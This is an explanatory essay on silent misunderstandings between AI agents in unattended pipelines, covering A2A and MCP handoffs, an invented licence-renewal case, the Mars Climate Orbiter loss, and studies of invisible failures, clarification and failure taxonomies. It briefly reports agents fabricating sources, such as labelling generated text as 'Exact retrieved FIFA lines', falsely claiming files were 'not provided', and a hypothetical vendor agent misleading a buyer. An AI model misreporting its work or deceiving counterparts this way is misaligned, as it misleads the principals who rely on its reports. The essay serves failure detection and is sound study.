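# Detecting Silent Misunderstanding Between AI Agents When No Human Reacts

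## Agent pipelines and what counts as a silent misunderstanding

A silent misunderstanding between AI agents happens when one agent interprets another's message differently from what the sender meant, and no human or machine registers an error. The receiving agent then does competent work based on the wrong interpretation. Companies increasingly connect agents directly to each other, so there is often no person reading the messages who might notice.

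An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools and messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model plus the software around it, which provides tools, ways of exchanging messages, and a memory that keeps context between steps. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, a result or a fact to another. Agents form a pipeline when the outputs of some become the inputs of others. A trace is the record of one run of the pipeline, including all the messages, tool calls and results.

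Pipelines come in a few common shapes. In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output and usually sees little else. In other systems, one coordinator splits the task among workers, so its interpretation of the task reaches all of them. In a group of peers, all the agents talk to each other and any agent might correct any other, but perhaps none of them has the original instruction. Real companies mix these shapes. Reid and colleagues describe a personnel agent that processes a new employee and has to coordinate with an IT agent that sets up accounts and a finance agent that sets up pay. Different departments may well have automated those jobs separately, at different times.

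### How agents pass messages

Agents from different companies need a common format for handoffs, and two open standards are in wide use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that reads the stock list through MCP, then orders a missing ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the steps of such an exchange. The supplier's agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. The manager's agent reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. The supplier's agent may then open a task, which has an ID and a state that changes as the work goes on, and return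 the result as an "artifact". The sender never sees the other agent's tools, memory or internal plan. Google published A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), which describes agents delegating tasks "without a human brokering the handoff".

An A2A task is always in one of nine states. Four of them end the task (completed, failed, cancelled, rejected), and two pause it until the sender supplies more input or an authorisation. No state stands for "misunderstood", and it is hard to see how one could, since the agent that sets the state is the one that misread the message. MCP has a similar pause. In the version that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July 2026, a tool that lacks a parameter or needs a confirmation can return a result marked "input required", and the caller repeats the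 request with the answer attached. Both protocols rely on the receiving side to notice that something is missing.

The standards therefore guarantee less than they might appear to. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent protocols on whether a message arrives, whether its structure parses, and whether both sides mean the same thing by it. It finds increasingly mature support for the first two and little for the third. For example, a human travel agent told to book a flight to Springfield would ask whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts, but the surveyed protocols have no built-in step for asking. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar request, for a flight to New York "next Tuesday". The message parses, and the receiving agent can then ask, refuse, or guess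 the airport and the date, but if it guesses, nobody is told that the request was ambiguous.

Jones and Blount describe A2A extensions, which two agents can both declare to add structured fields for a particular trade, such as retail checkout. A field called "price per unit" would have a definite meaning, unlike the word "price" alone. But someone has to foresee the need for the field, and the agent that fills it in has to follow its definition.

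### The licence renewal

An invented company uses a pipeline of four agents to manage its software contracts. The principal, a purchasing manager, writes, "renew the licences unless the price rises by more than 5%". The manager means the price per seat, which is the price for one employee to use the software. The first agent interprets it the same way and forwards the sentence word for word to the second agent, along with last year's bill and the vendor's new offer.

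| | Last year | This year's offer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 200 | 185 | −7.5% |
| Price per seat | $100 | $112 | +12% |
| Total bill | $20,000 | $20,720 | +3.6% |

The second agent reads "price" as the total bill, finds a rise of 3.6% and renews. The third agent files the contract, and the fourth reports to the manager that it was "renewed within the cap". Every message is well formed and all the arithmetic is right. But the manager meant the price per seat, which could be at most $105, or $19,425 for 185 seats. The company has therefore committed to paying $1,295 more than the manager allowed.

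When the number of seats stays the same, the two readings agree on every offer, because the total bill and the price per seat rise by the same percentage. Testing the pipeline only on renewals of equal size would therefore never reveal the problem. It appears here because the company is dropping 15 seats. On the second agent's reading, 185 seats may cost up to $21,000, which is about $113.51 each. Any offer above $105 and up to $113.51 a seat therefore leads to a renewal that the manager would have refused.

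When the company grows, the error has the opposite effect. An offer of 210 seats at $104 is a rise of 4% per seat but 9.2% in total, so the second agent would let the licences lapse. People would notice that quickly because they would lose access to the software, which doesn't happen when the company overpays.

Something close to this happens in recorded runs. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs of systems in which each agent worked for a different principal, and sorted the failures into 20 kinds. One kind, "scope distortion", occurs when a constraint on a delegated task, such as a price ceiling, a renewal cap or an approval step, disappears or changes as the task is passed down. The match is not exact, because the licence pipeline serves a single principal. They also say that their claims concern which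 failures occur, not how often; other studies address how often agents misread each other. A constraint can also go missing without any misreading. In one of their customer-records tasks, a coordinator received a legal decision that capped renewal increases at 7% and never passed it to the agent in charge of the customer database.

### A definition

We need to distinguish what the sender means, the message itself, what the receiver takes the message to mean, and any difference between the two meanings that matters to the task.

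"Content" sounds like something in a mind, and it would be awkward if the definition depended on whether language models have one. A more modest notion is enough. The content of an instruction can be treated as the set of verdicts it gives across possible cases. Write *n*₀ and *p*₀ for last year's seats and price per seat, and *n*₁ and *p*₁ for this year's. Then the manager's instruction has the content

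renew if and only if *p*₁ ≤ 1.05 *p*₀,

and the second agent acts on

renew if and only if *n*₁*p*₁ ≤ 1.05 *n*₀*p*₀.

The message is an English sentence compatible with both what the sender intended and what the receiver understood. A misunderstanding has occurred at a handoff when these two readings lead to different verdicts in at least one case that the task could realistically bring up. For a message that states a fact, the verdicts are the conclusions that a reader may draw from it.

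The word "realistically" is necessary because no two readers agree about every conceivable case. The manager and the second agent might also differ over a seat that two part-time employees share, or an offer in another currency, and if every such difference counted, every handoff would be a misunderstanding. Deciding which cases are realistic takes judgement about the task, so two people who count misunderstandings in the same traces can reach different totals.

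It is also hard in practice to find out what each party meant. An investigator can ask the manager, but has to infer an agent's interpretation from what it did, what it wrote to others, and how it answers test cases ("the offer is 185 seats at $112; does the condition hold?"). Because the agent generates these answers afterward, they are evidence of its earlier interpretation, not proof.

The definition doesn't depend on who was at fault. The manager could have written "price per seat", the first agent could have specified it, and the second could have asked.

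*Silent Semantic Drift*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger normalphd, describes much the same failure under that name. In its example, an order specifies "the standard concentration" of a chemical. Each agent looks up "standard" in its own catalogue, the catalogues differ, and both sides record an agreement. The post borrows the psychologist Herbert Clark's idea that people in conversation constantly check their common ground with nods, repetitions and phrases like "so what you're saying is". Agents exchange almost none of these signals. The illustration is a good one, but the argument rests on it, and the post has no measurements of its own. The post's definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires the two sides to diverge gradually over many turns, whereas a single message is enough in the licence case.

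### Silent to whom?

A misunderstanding is silent when it produces no event that a person or monitor treats as an error. A monitor is a program, model or procedure that watches a run and raises a warning. Whether a misunderstanding is silent therefore depends on who is watching and what they look for, and the licence run has four possible observers.

The first agent, the sender, sees its task reach the state "completed". Over A2A it sees little else, because the receiver's reasoning stays on the receiver's side. If the second agent had written back "bill up 3.6%, renewed", the sender would have had the evidence, but it might not have acted on it. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, no agent ever checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

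The receiving agent can't tell a wrong reading from a right one when the wrong reading fits all the information it has. The second agent had a sentence, two prices, two seat counts and a calculation that came out under 5%. If it had noticed that "price" could mean two things, it could have paused and asked.

Whether the monitor catches the misunderstanding depends on what it checks. A monitor that checks response codes, message formats and arithmetic will pass this run. A rule that compares this year's price per seat with last year's would stop the renewal, but only someone who already knew what the manager meant by "price" would have written that rule.

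Only the manager, as the principal, is left to notice the misunderstanding. The manager reads "renewed within the cap", which is true under the second agent's interpretation but false under the manager's, and includes no figure that might reveal the difference. The manager may find out when the invoice arrives, next year, or never. A correction, a repeated request or a sign of annoyance would end the silence, but an unattended pipeline runs without such reactions.

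A silent misunderstanding can still be visible in the trace. The trace of this run contains 200, 185, $100 and $112, and an auditor who knew what to look for would need about a minute to find the problem. Whether a misunderstanding is silent therefore depends on how people and monitors actually watched the run, and adding a monitor may make the same misunderstanding no longer silent, even if the agents don't change.

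### Failures that look similar

Some other failures can leave the same bad contract behind, and they call for different remedies.

A crash stops the run, or at least leaves a task marked "failed". If the vendor's offer had come as a file the second agent could not open, somebody would have had an error message to read.

Missing knowledge is a gap in what an agent knows that doesn't come from misreading a message. For example, the second agent might have had no record of last year's bill. Shekkizhar and colleagues found a quiet form of this, in which agents wrote in their final documents that certain files were "not provided" when another agent in the directory had them. Nobody had asked that agent for the files, so there was no message to misunderstand.

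In a fabrication, an agent makes up content. It might report an offer of $104 a seat that the vendor never made, and the other agents might understand the report perfectly and act on it. In one recorded run, an analyst agent labelled model-generated text as "Exact retrieved FIFA lines" and later admitted that it had overclaimed. A fabrication can be just as silent as a misreading, but to catch it a monitor has to check whether the claim has a source rather than whether two parties understood the same words in the same way.

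Parties can disagree openly only if they understand each other. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran a simulated security incident in which an analyst agent told the lead agent that the wrong machine, vpn-gw-1, had been isolated when the evidence pointed to vpn-gw-2. The lead refused to change the target. The analyst described the right machine in the text of its report but still entered the wrong one in the field for the contained machine. The result was wrong, but a search of the trace for objections would have found one.

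Deception can be hard to distinguish from misunderstanding. Suppose the vendor's agent had written "price up only 3.6%", hoping that the buyer would not look at the seats. If the buyer's agent took the message as the vendor's agent wanted, the content as taken would match the intended content, so by the definition there would be no misunderstanding between the two. But the trace might look identical if the vendor's agent had innocently talked about the total. Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise conclude that an outside observer of the false "not provided" statements can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate lie without logs of what the agent had access to.

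Goal drift is a growing gap between the goal an agent was given and the goal its actions serve. It overlaps with silent misunderstanding because a misreading can start it, but it can also have other causes.

### Hard cases

*Two misreadings that cancel out.* Suppose that the second agent reads "price" as the total bill and also misreads the vendor's offer as covering last year's 200 seats. It computes 200 × $112 = $22,400, a rise of 12%, and refuses to renew, as the manager wanted. The definition still counts two misunderstandings because both matter to the task. The reading of "price" decides renewals, and the seat count decides how many seats somebody will order. If an engineer later corrects only the way the agent reads seat counts, the pipeline will start to approve 12% increases in the per-seat price, and the engineer's correct fix will look like the cause.

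*A right result from a wrong reading.* Now suppose the offer is 185 seats at $103. The price per seat has risen by 3% and the total bill has fallen by about 4.7%, so both readings lead to "renew". Judged by outcome alone, nothing went wrong in this run. It still counts as a misunderstanding under the definition, because an offer of $112 is realistic and would lead the two readings to different decisions. No check of the final result can detect such cases, and including them makes the total depend on which "realistic" cases the person counting thinks up. But leaving them out is worse for anyone who wants a warning, because it means waiting for an offer that does damage. A sensible count would separate misreadings that changed the result of the run from those that could have.

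An instruction can be so vague that nothing definite was meant by it. If the manager had written "keep licence costs reasonable", there might be no fact about whether a 12% rise per seat is acceptable, because the manager has never thought about it. In that case, an agent that renews at $112 has not misread the instruction. An agent that renews at $500 has, because even a vague instruction rules some things out. Between those prices, the failure is that nobody asked what increase would be acceptable.

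Fleming and colleagues gave two models flight requests that didn't specify an airline. With a single call and no chance to ask questions, Claude Sonnet got none of the 57 ambiguous requests right, and Gemma, a weaker model, got 16%. The scores depend on the dataset's annotations, which record one correct airline for each request. If a traveller had no preference, the same booking would not have been a misunderstanding. One can't tell from the message and the booking alone whether the traveller had a preference, which complicates measurement.

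The sender may already have misread the principal. Suppose the first agent takes the manager's "price" to mean the total bill and writes to the second agent, "renew unless the total bill rises by more than 5%". The second agent understands this correctly and renews. The misunderstanding is between the manager and the first agent, so even a careful check of the handoff between the agents, in which the second repeats the instruction and the first confirms it, would pass. The definition therefore has to apply to each handoff separately, including the one from the human. We also need to compare what the principal meant with what the last agent did.

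### Mars Climate Orbiter

Human teams have made this kind of mistake even with written specifications and months to find it. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars on 23 September 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss* reports that one team had used English units while the other used metric, and quotes Edward Stone, then the laboratory's director, on the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error."

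NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes the mechanism. The spacecraft steadied itself with flywheels and fired small thrusters to shed the momentum that built up in them. Each firing nudged the spacecraft slightly off its path. A ground program recorded the strength of each firing in a file, which the navigators at JPL used to work out where the spacecraft was going. The interface specification called for newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' calculations underestimated every nudge by a factor of 4.45. The firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and the small errors added up.

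In the terms used above, the message was a number, which the program produced in pound-seconds and the navigators read as newton-seconds. The navigators read it as the agreed document specified. The sending side had departed from the agreement, which is one reason to keep blame out of the definition.

For about the first four months of the flight, format errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation made the file unusable. The teams noticed and repaired those faults. From April 1999 the file was correctly formatted but still used the wrong units.

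The error was silent to any check of the format, but only partly silent to the navigators. Within a week of starting to use the file, they could see that it understated the effect of the firings, but not why. Radio tracking shows motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust pointed across that line. The spacecraft also computed its own velocity changes in the right units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. The board thought that an early comparison of those figures with the tracking data might have exposed the problem. The navigators dealt with the discrepancies by e-mail instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, so their concerns never properly reached the spacecraft team or the project's managers.

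The final course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive down to 80 km, and later reconstruction put the true figure at 57 km. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators met with the spacecraft engineers to go over the discrepancies, and by 29 September they knew about the pound-seconds. The unit error was not the only cause, as the board also listed eight contributing causes, including thin staffing and poor training.

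## What a human reaction tells a system, and what is lost without it

The Mars Climate Orbiter navigators could see that something was wrong because they had tracking data to compare with the file. People in conversation get similar evidence every few seconds, which lets them fix most misunderstandings before they cause harm. Users of AI systems give some of this evidence when they correct an answer or repeat a request. An agent that works only with other agents may never receive it.

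### How people check that they were understood

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) quotes a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that he had spoken the question but hadn't asked it until she understood him. "Grounding" is their term for how two people establish that one has understood the other. It succeeds when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes, so the standard depends on what is at stake. For example, callers to British directory enquiries repeated back the number the operator gave them more than 70% of the time.

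Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod or "uh huh", continued attention, or a reply that fits. They reject the rule of assuming understanding unless there is a sign of trouble, such as a puzzled look, because people who followed it would often accept things they had little reason to accept. An unattended pipeline follows that rule when it counts every run without an error message as a success.

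A fitting reply is usually good evidence of understanding, because a misunderstanding tends to show up in the reply. In one comic exchange, a woman asks Chico where she can get a hold of him, and he answers that he is very ticklish. But a reply reveals a misunderstanding only if the wrong reading leads to a different reply. In the licence example, "renewed within the cap" fits whether "price" means the price per seat or the total bill.

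Clark and Brennan report a 1977 finding by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks that speakers prefer to correct themselves, and to do so without prompting. This saves work for both people, since a listener's correction takes extra turns and the speaker still has to accept it. Corrections by the other person take much more effort in letters and e-mail, where the two are not present at the same time, so writers revise before they send.

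Messages between agents resemble e-mail in that the sender can revise them and either side can reread them. But asking a question takes less effort between agents than by e-mail, only a few seconds and some computing. So the listener's effort, which explains a lot about human conversation, poorly explains why an agent fails to ask.

### What a product team can see

Chatbot logs preserve some of these cues. The table compares them with what an agent pipeline's log would contain.

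| Cue in conversation | In a chatbot's log | In a pipeline's log |
|---|---|---|
| The listener objects or asks | A correction, a repeated request, frustration | A request for clarification, if an agent makes one |
| Acknowledgement | Thanks or praise | A receipt, or the state "completed" |
| A fitting reply | The user builds on the answer | The next agent builds on the result |
| Continued attention | The user stays or leaves | The next agent runs whenever it gets input |

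The last row shows the clearest loss. A user who gives up on a chatbot stops writing, and a product team can count how often that happens. An agent further down a pipeline doesn't lose patience, so the team learns nothing from the fact that it carried on.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, measured how much human cues reveal. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024. They took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. AI models labelled each conversation as a success or a failure. A failure counted as visible if the user noticed and reacted, invisible if the user did not, and mixed if the user reacted to some problems and missed others.

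| | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

Failures occurred in 63% of the conversations, and in most of those the user gave no sign of it. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for overt reactions would catch just 12% of failures. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because users also react in the mixed cases, where they respond to some problems but not others. A detector that caught every complaint would flag about 21% of the failed conversations, though it would miss some of the problems in them.

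Two of their categories matter most here. In a "silent mismatch", the AI serves a different goal from the user's, but the response is plausible enough that neither side notices. This is close to the silent misunderstanding between agents defined earlier, with a person as the sender. In a "confidence trap", the AI gives wrong information with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Users could in principle spot a silent mismatch because they know what they wanted, but those in a confidence trap often asked because they didn't know the answer, so they have little to check it against.

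The 79% overstates how often people fail to react when they have the chance, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so couldn't correct anything in the log. Among conversations with several turns, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%, which is the better estimate. It also suggests that the reactions of people who stay in a conversation are a fairly useful sign of failure, though far from a reliable one.

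### Newer models and AI labellers

The chatbots in WildChat are old, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single-message conversations and had four newer models answer them, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but little can be concluded from this because no user saw the new answers or could react to them.

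The rerun is more informative about which faults persist. Sonnet 4.6 did not drift off topic, as some of the original answers had. The share of answers that went ahead without clarifying an unclear request fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, and the share that silently assumed something fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. These last two habits, which produce silent misunderstandings, each declined by less than half.

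In this sample, 41.7% of the original single-message conversations failed, which is oddly low given the overall rate of 63%. If 41.7% were typical of single-message conversations, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail to reach 63% overall. The small sample may have been unusual, or the labels may vary between labelling runs. Either way, the comparison between old and new models is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

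The labels are the main weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the final labels, and Potts and Sudhof compared its judgments with GPT-5.4's on 10,000 conversations, using Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). When the two models judged raw transcripts, kappa was only 0.62, so Potts and Sudhof switched to two stages. Models first tagged each conversation for 63 possible signals, such as "user corrects AI" or "factual error", and the labellers then judged a short report of those tags without seeing the conversation. Kappa rose to 0.84.

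The labellers now shared a summary, which would raise agreement even if the summary were wrong. Two models can also agree on a mistake. Potts and Sudhof developed their categories by reviewing transcripts by hand, but the agreement scores compare models with each other, not with people. In the rerun, Opus 4.6 also graded its own answers.

The models agreed fairly well on whether a user had corrected the AI (0.70) or repeated a request (0.61). They agreed much less on whether the AI had made a silent assumption (0.20) or gone ahead without clarifying (0.21). Corrections and repeated requests appear in the text, but to find a silent assumption, a labeller has to work out what the user wanted and what the AI took for granted. A monitor for agents would face the same problem.

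### Dissatisfaction that users don't put into words

Perhaps a subtler detector could pick up users who are unhappy but don't say so. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 107 English ChatGPT dialogues in which users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to pick out the user messages that came right after such a response, which were 147 of 824, or 17.8%. A detector's score is the share of its warnings that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%.

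The best detector, a small language model that Saito and colleagues trained on the task, scored 33.1% from the user's latest message alone and 33.2% when it also had the user's previous message. GPT-5.1, which got instructions but no training, scored about 26%. So the user's next message is a weak signal of dissatisfaction.

It isn't clear that the reaction added much. The same small model scored 32.0% when it saw only the chatbot's response, and scores varied by several points between random splits of the data. The user's message did help GPT-5.1, which scored about 20% with the chatbot's response alone.

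Dissatisfaction is hard to detect from a user's next message. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop and then wrote "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". Both had marked the response in between as dissatisfying, but many satisfied users would write the same words. A method that looked for changes between consecutive user messages did well in English (32.8%) but lost its advantage in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, where the samples were very small.

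Together, the studies find that information is lost both because many users don't notice a failure and because those who do often write something that looks like an ordinary next request.

### Does a pipeline lose anything, then?

The usual argument for worrying about agent pipelines is that a human complaint is an independent signal, because the person complaining knows what they wanted and doesn't share the system's misreading. A pipeline has no such person between its first and last agents, so its misunderstandings should last longer.

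A user's reaction is independent of the agents' error in some failures but not in others. The purchasing manager knows that "price" meant the price per seat, whatever the second agent believed, and so could object to a renewal at $112 if the manager saw that figure. In a confidence trap, the user relies on the AI for the fact that is wrong, so the user's satisfaction is hardly independent of the error. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can check whether the code works.

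Given how many failures draw no reaction at all, it might seem that a pipeline has little to lose. I think this overlooks repetition.

If 21% of users react to a given fault, the chance that twenty users all stay silent about it is 0.79²⁰, or less than 1%. A product team with thousands of users will therefore hear about such a fault quickly. The calculation is too generous because it assumes that every fault is equally likely to draw a reaction, and nobody complains about an error that no user can recognise. Still, even when each user is unlikely to react, having many users makes it likely that someone will. If the agents in a pipeline accept the wrong reading every time, running the pipeline more often gives no additional warning.

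The claim that misunderstandings last longer in pipelines is an inference, since neither Potts and Sudhof nor Saito and colleagues measured how long a fault lasted. Whether they do probably depends on how soon the output reaches somebody who knows what it should look like.

Pipelines also have the advantage that they can record everything. Potts and Sudhof found their invisible failures by reviewing logs, without any help from the users, and a pipeline's trace can include tool calls and intermediate results that a chat log lacks. But the trace may not show how each agent interpreted a message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received. In its example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving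 from head office. A log entry reading "executive, from head office" would reveal the mistake, which could not be detected from the contractor's request alone.

### Agents that ask

An agent could also supply the missing signal itself by asking what a message means. Both A2A and MCP let the receiving side pause and request more input, but the agent has to decide to do so, and experiments with unclear instructions suggest that agents seldom do.

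*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete, and each of the others leaves the goal, the context or a constraint either ambiguous or missing. The study tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools), with 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and respected the constraints in the complete version.

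| Instructions | Completed | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The licence instruction has an ambiguous constraint. When constraints were ambiguous, the agents finished almost as many tasks as with complete instructions, but more than half of the finished runs broke a constraint. The zero for missing constraints is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks, because nobody had told them the rule they broke.

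Nobody answered the agents' questions during these runs. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average for the same model, harness and task under complete instructions. This is optimistic because real answers can be incomplete, but the gain for constraints is still only about three points.

The missing-constraint row also roughly shows how often agents asked. No run succeeded without a question, so the whole 3.2% comes from runs in which the agent asked. If the tasks in those runs were of average difficulty, they would have succeeded about 76.5% of the time with complete instructions, which means that agents asked in roughly 4% of runs. When the goal was missing, the potential gain from questions was 24 points. A plausible explanation is that an agent without a goal gets stuck, while an agent with an unclear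 constraint can carry on, which is when silent misunderstandings arise.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a question about a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often pick one reading and answer. The paper proposes training a model by rewarding each clarifying question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier benchmarks. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and increasingly so as the dialogue went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing values instead of asking for them.

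Designers can make asking for clarification an explicit option. *Drift-Bench* (2026) gives agents five clarification actions: request a missing value, offer a choice between readings, propose an alternative, confirm a risky step, and report an obstacle. The second agent in the licence pipeline needed to offer a choice between "per seat" and "in total", but it could have done so only if it had noticed that both readings were possible.

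In these experiments the questions go to a user, a simulated user or a controller. *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang et al., 2025) studied questions between agents. Human annotators read 824 execution logs message by message and sorted the handoff errors into four types. Corrupted results, such as a wrong fact or unit that later agents reuse, made up 36.8%, and missing details 29.1%. In 27.3% the agents used the same word or name for different things, the type closest to the licence case. The remaining 6.8% were tasks handed to an agent with the wrong skills.

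Lin and colleagues then added a separate small model, AgentAsk, that inspects every handoff and decides whether to interrupt, which agent to question and what to ask. It learned first from examples by a stronger model and then by trial and error, with rewards for questions that resolved the issue and penalties for asking too often. They tested it in four existing multi-agent systems on school mathematics, harder mathematics, general knowledge and two sets of programming problems. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.45 points, and by 4.4 to 4.7 points with GPT-5 in the same role.

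On school mathematics, adding a clarifier raised accuracy by 1.4 points even when the clarifier was GPT-4o-mini, the same model that ran the agents, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from adding a stronger model. The gain was 1.6 points with AgentAsk and 1.8 with GPT-5. AgentAsk added about 8% to the running time and 5% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%.

The results are encouraging but provide limited evidence about silent misunderstanding. The test problems mostly have definite answers and clear instructions, so there was no manager whose meaning the agents could miss. A single question resolved 82.5% of the missing details but only 58.3% of the cases where agents meant different things by the same word. AgentAsk counted a problem as resolved when it detected no need to ask again, so a misreading it shared with the agents would also count as resolved.

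### What a substitute for the complaint must do

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) offers a precise way to state what is missing when no human reacts. In the theory, a "user" has a goal that a "server" could help it achieve, but the two may not share a language. The standard example is a computer that has to print an image on a printer whose format it doesn't know. An imaginary referee watches what happens and decides whether the user has achieved the goal.

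The user can't consult the referee. It needs a test of its own that stands in for the referee's verdict, which Goldreich and colleagues call "sensing". A sensing test gives a yes or a no, and it should meet two conditions:

- *Safety*: whenever the exchange is making no progress towards the goal, the test gives a no, perhaps after a delay.
- *Viability*: there is some server with which the test always gives a yes.

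A test without safety misses failures, and a test without viability raises false alarms. If the test is good enough in both respects, the user can overcome the initial misunderstanding by trying different ways of communicating in turn and dropping each one when the test indicates failure. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* describes sensing as inherently necessary for compatibility among diverse, independently designed devices. Goldreich and colleagues prove that sensing is necessary for goals that a user must achieve in a single session, though not for goals pursued over an endless series of sessions.

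In the licence example, the first agent is the user, acting for the manager, and the second agent is the server. The referee's verdict is based on what the manager meant, so a renewal is right only if the price per seat rises by no more than 5%. The second agent counts as helpful in the theory's sense because it would have decided correctly if the message had included the words "price per seat". The table shows the results of four possible tests on three renewals, each compared with last year's 200 seats at $100.

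| Test | 185 seats at $112 (wrong to renew) | 185 seats at $103 (right) | 210 seats at $104 (right) | Safe? | Viable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task reached "completed" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reject every decision | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The decision fits the price per seat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The decision fits both the price per seat and the total bill | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

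The per-seat test is the only one that meets both conditions, but whoever sets it up has to know what the manager meant. If the first agent had also read "price" as the total bill, the renewal at $112 would have passed its test.

Designing the test that uses both readings requires less knowledge, because the designer only has to realise that "price" could mean two things. The test fails the viability condition because it rejects the good offer of 210 seats at $104, but a rejection doesn't have to block the renewal. The pipeline can send the manager a question instead, and after one answer it can switch to the per-seat test.

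By the same standard, human complaints are a poor way to detect failures, since so many failures draw no complaint. A substitute could therefore miss many failures and still do as well. But it can't rely on the tested agent's own judgment, because the agent's report comes from the same interpretation as its decision.

The theory's main guarantee also tolerates some early failures. That is reasonable for a printer that wastes a few sheets of paper, but a company that renews its licences once a year can't try out interpretations on real contracts. Goldreich and colleagues show that it can help to explore by giving the server small practice cases whose results don't matter. Before any real offer arrives, the first agent could ask the second what it would do with an offer of 185 seats at $112. The answer "renew" would reveal the misreading, whereas asking about 200 seats at $112 would not, because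 both readings reject that offer.

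## Misinterpretation that nobody flags

Agents rarely test each other with practice cases, so researchers have to search the traces of finished runs to learn how agents misread each other. They have labelled several thousand traces and found that unflagged errors are common. Misreadings of another agent are much harder to count, and most figures that seem to measure them cover a broader category.

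### MAST and its 14 kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which many later studies use as a starting point. They read 150 traces of agent teams working on coding, mathematics and general tasks, named the failures they found, and revised the definitions until separate annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88. A language model, whose agreement with the human annotators was 0.77, then applied the definitions to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks (software kits for building agent teams). The 0.88 figure therefore covers only human labels on a small sample.

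MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. System design issues, such as repeating steps or disobeying the task specification, make up 44.2% of the labelled failures. Inter-agent misalignment makes up 32.3%, and poor checking of the result 23.5%. The table lists the six kinds of misalignment, with examples from the invented licence pipeline.

| Kind of misalignment | Share of all failures | What it could look like in the licence pipeline |
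|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and action don't match | 13.2% | The second agent works out that the price per seat is over the limit, then renews |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | The second agent starts comparing rival vendors and never decides on the renewal |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The second agent picks one meaning of "price" without asking |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | The agents start the discussion again and lose the seat count they had agreed |
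| Ignored another agent's input | 1.9% | The first agent writes "per seat", and the second still uses the total bill |
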